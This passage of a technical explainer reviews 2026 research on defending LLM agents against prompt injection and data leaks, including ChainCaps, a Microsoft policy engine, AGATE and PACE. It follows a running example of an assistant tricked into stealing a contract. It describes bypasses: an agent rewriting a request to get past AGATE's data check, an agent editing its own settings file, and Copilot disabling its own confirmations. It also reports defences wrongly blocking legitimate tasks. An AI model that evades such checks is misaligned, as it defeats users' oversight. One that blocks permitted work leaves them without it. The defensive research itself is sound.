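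*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without an attacker. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues the reason, even though every tool has worked properly. The paper proposes four kinds of rule: flows to block, actions that must follow other actions, flows to allow without asking, and flows that need the user's confirmation. In this example, the agent would have to notify everyone at the meeting but would need the user's permission to include private details.

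Doshi and colleagues checked these rules in a formal model. The checker quickly found leaks when the rules were absent, but none within the limits of its search once they were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the attendees under the rules. They assumed that every piece of data has a correct label such as "private", which today's tools don't reliably provide.

### ChainCaps: permissions that can only shrink

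Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, published a working system of this kind in May 2026. Each piece of data carries a list of the places it may still go, which the paper calls its budget. When a tool combines several inputs, the result may go only where all of them could go and where the tool's own rules allow:

budget of the result = tool's limit ∩ budget of input 1 ∩ budget of input 2 ∩ …

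The sign ∩ means "what the lists have in common". Suppose an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public pay figures from the web:

- the salaries may go only to the user's screen;
- the public figures may go to the screen or out by email;
- the summarising tool allows both.

The screen is the only destination in all three lists, so the agent can show the summary to the user, but ChainCaps blocks an email containing it. Rewriting the summary further can't restore the permission to send it, which only a signed, single-use exception can do.

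The researchers tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, three times each. Attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without ChainCaps and 0% to 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks, and the check added about 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call.

The loss of usefulness can be greater than those completion rates suggest. ChainCaps can't trace which words in a model's input influenced its answer, so it applies the restrictions on everything in the input to whatever the model writes. One confidential file can therefore restrict the rest of a session. On a harder set of ordinary tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% when it reset the restrictions between tasks.

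Its results also depend on people describing the tools and data correctly. In one comparison, it blocked every attack with expert descriptions but only 27.3% with naive ones, and with the naive ones agents completed only half of the ordinary tasks. Jiang and colleagues say that it can't follow data through channels it doesn't monitor, such as a script the agent writes and runs later. Most of the remaining successful attacks used gaps like this.

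The wording of the budget would be critical for the office assistant. If the contract could go to "any address in the settings file", the attacker could still widen the permission by getting the assistant to edit the file, so the list of permitted destinations has to be somewhere the agent can't change. Resetting restrictions between tasks creates another gap, because the assistant might read a false note from memory a week later and treat it as ordinary data. The team would need to restrict anything it reads from memory too.

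### Combining the restrictions on each tool

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a Microsoft policy engine that works mainly on tools. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data may be, whether it can send data out, and which networks it may run in. Before a session starts, the engine combines the policies of all the requested tools, keeping the strictest setting. It refuses the session if the combined policy is contradictory.

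Checking tools only in pairs can miss a conflict among the whole set. Suppose one tool may run in networks A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair has a network in common, but no network allows all three.

The engine has two modes. The stricter one requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. The looser one drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data out. On a catalogue of 16 policies covering 32 tools, the results were:

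| | Stricter mode | Looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies refused | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Groups of three refused | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures measure how much the engine refuses. They don't show how many attacks it would stop or how much legitimate work it would prevent, and the figures would change with a different catalogue. In this catalogue, neither mode lets the email tool share a session with a tool under any other policy, so the office assistant couldn't run at all. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions, but the company would then have to control whatever passes between those sessions.

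While a session runs, the engine also records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. In one walkthrough, an agent reads salary records and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the engine ends the session. Schneider and colleagues give only three such walkthroughs and don't measure an attack rate. The engine also depends on the labels, and they expect some tool developers to prefer permissive ones, so they want a central security team to set minimum levels.

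### AGATE: who approved this, and where did the data come from?

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) takes a third approach. Before a tool runs, AGATE checks whether someone with authority approved the action and whether the data may go to the intended destination. Each approval covers one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A sentence in a document claiming that the user has already agreed doesn't count as approval. To trace data, AGATE keeps fingerprints of short fragments of what the agent has read and looks for them in what the agent tries to send.

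This fits the contract theft well. The user's approval of one address wouldn't cover another. AGATE also holds supported changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator approves them. But the false note looks ordinary, so the operator would have to check where the address came from.

In the tests, AGATE blocked a simulated request to delete emails permanently, but the agent got around the data check by rewriting the request's details, and a later attempt went through. Paraphrasing or translating data can defeat the fragment matching in the same way. AGATE can also miss changes to memory made through shell commands, and effects that occur after a tool has finished.

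AGATE blocked something in six of 11 harmless file-handling scenarios. Five of the eight blocks stopped legitimate reuse of a file's contents, and two came from misleading matches on file names. A block didn't necessarily make the whole task fail, and the researchers didn't measure how often it did. They also can't say how much AGATE reduces successful attacks, because the runs with and without blocking used different agent platforms.

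### Why blocking every risky path is too blunt

A path shows that outside text could influence an action, but the user may have asked for that. When a user asks the assistant to email a summary of a web page, the path is much the same as when text on the page causes the assistant to send an email the user didn't ask for.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measured the difference in October. PACE computes a cut just before each tool call and separately checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. On a sample from AgentDojo, a common set of agent tests, the two checks gave these results:

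| Defence | Successful attacks | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Cutting paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Checking the request only | 0% | 64.6% |

The complete system lost at most three percentage points of useful work across the full benchmarks, but on a sample from another benchmark it lost half. The tested version could restore a blocked call if the request authorised it. This saves useful work but removes the formal guarantee that every risky path stays cut.

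A team could therefore use the graph to decide where to put a check, and the user's request to decide what the check should allow. For the office assistant, the check belongs on the settings edit and should test whether the user asked to add that address.

### When an estimate expires

Any of these controls, and the estimate behind them, describes the agent on the day somebody examined it.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to redo |
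|---|---|---|
| A new tool or skill | The list of paths | Work out again what the agent can reach, and test new paths |
| A new version of a tool or skill | The description of what it does | Review the description, then do the same |
| A new model | The success rate of each step | Rerun the tests |
| A change the agent makes to itself | Any of these | Check the change before it takes effect |

Changing the model alone can greatly change how often attacks succeed. In the ChainCaps tests without a defence, attacks succeeded 67.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 and 25.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer model can also be worse, as the SCR-Bench results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed. The attack graph may stay the same, but a team that keeps the old success rates could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

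A reviewer can also inspect a skill carefully and still not know what an agent will do with it. Li and colleagues describe an email skill whose code sends whatever text the model writes. The skill's instructions could call for a standard greeting or for a password. The code is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the code would miss a change in the instructions.

### Updating the answer without starting again

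After a change, the set of things an agent can reach can be updated instead of recomputed from scratch. Spera proves that the capability rules used for closure are equivalent to propositional Datalog, which has no variables, so `approved(Address)` becomes a separate fact for each address. Any set of capability rules can be translated into such a program and back without changing the reachable outcomes, safe sets or minimal unsafe sets. Methods that database researchers developed for updating Datalog results therefore also work for agents.

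One of these is called delete and re-derive. Suppose the office assistant's team removes the rule that lets the assistant obey a web page at once:

1. The software deletes every result that may have depended on the rule: the model's aim of sending the contract, the approved address, the contract in the model's input, and the theft.
2. It looks for other ways to derive them. The false note still gives the model the same aim, so all four results return.

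If the team removes the settings edit instead, the approved address and the theft disappear and nothing brings them back.

Adding a rule is simpler. Suppose the assistant, with its settings file now locked, gains a tool for submitting web forms. Under a new rule, the attacker gets the contract if the model aims to send it, has it in its input and can submit forms. All three conditions already hold, so the theft is possible again and locking the settings file is no longer a cut. The software finds this by checking one new rule.

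The work depends mainly on how many results a change affects. For a report on what the agent can reach and which additions would extend its reach, Spera gives these costs:

- starting again: proportional to |*V*| × (*n* + *mk*)
- updating: proportional to |Δ| × (*n* + *mk*)

Here |*V*| and *n* are both the number of capabilities, *m* is the number of rules, *k* is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and |Δ| is the number of results affected. If a change affects five results in a system with 1,000 capabilities, updating takes about 1/200 of the work. If it affects nearly everything, updating saves little. A single check for a forbidden outcome is fast either way.

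Spera also claims to prove that the advantage can grow without limit, but the example fails because its agent can already reach every capability, leaving no further additions for the slower method to test. The update method is still useful, though a small company with one assistant could recalculate everything instead.

The equivalence covers only what is possible, so updating the 0.158 requires new tests of any step whose success rate may have changed. The equivalence also leaves out capabilities whose meaning depends on context.

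### Checking a change before it takes effect

In Spera's model, adding a capability can make a safe agent unsafe but can never make an unsafe one safe. Each addition therefore needs a check, but a removal doesn't, because it can't create a new path. Turning off a safeguard counts as an addition. For example, when GitHub Copilot disabled its own confirmations, it gained the ability to run commands without asking.

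For a self-modifying agent, the check has to come before the change. The office assistant might send the contract seconds after editing its settings, so a scan that night would be too late.

It would be safer for the software to hold each change as a draft, add it to a copy of the rules and check whether a forbidden outcome has become reachable. The change could go ahead unless the check finds such an outcome, in which case the software would refuse it or ask the user. AGATE holds changes to memory files as drafts in this way, but an operator decides whether to accept them.

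The software also has to check changes one at a time. Otherwise it might approve two requests that are safe separately but not together, such as one agent's request to read private files and another's to send data out. PACE deals with a similar problem by recording which version of the agent's state and rules each decision used. If either changes before the tool runs, PACE cancels the call.

A new tool may have no rules, so the calculation would detect no problem with it. As a precaution, ChainCaps checks the names and descriptions of unknown tools for words that suggest they can send data or change something. In the researchers' tests, this caught every such tool but also flagged many harmless ones. Someone then has to describe each flagged tool properly before the agent can use it.

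The agent must also be unable to edit the checker or its rules, because one edit could disable all later checks. AGATE's design protects its settings for this reason, but a test of that protection used the wrong file location, so it didn't show whether an agent could reach the real settings.
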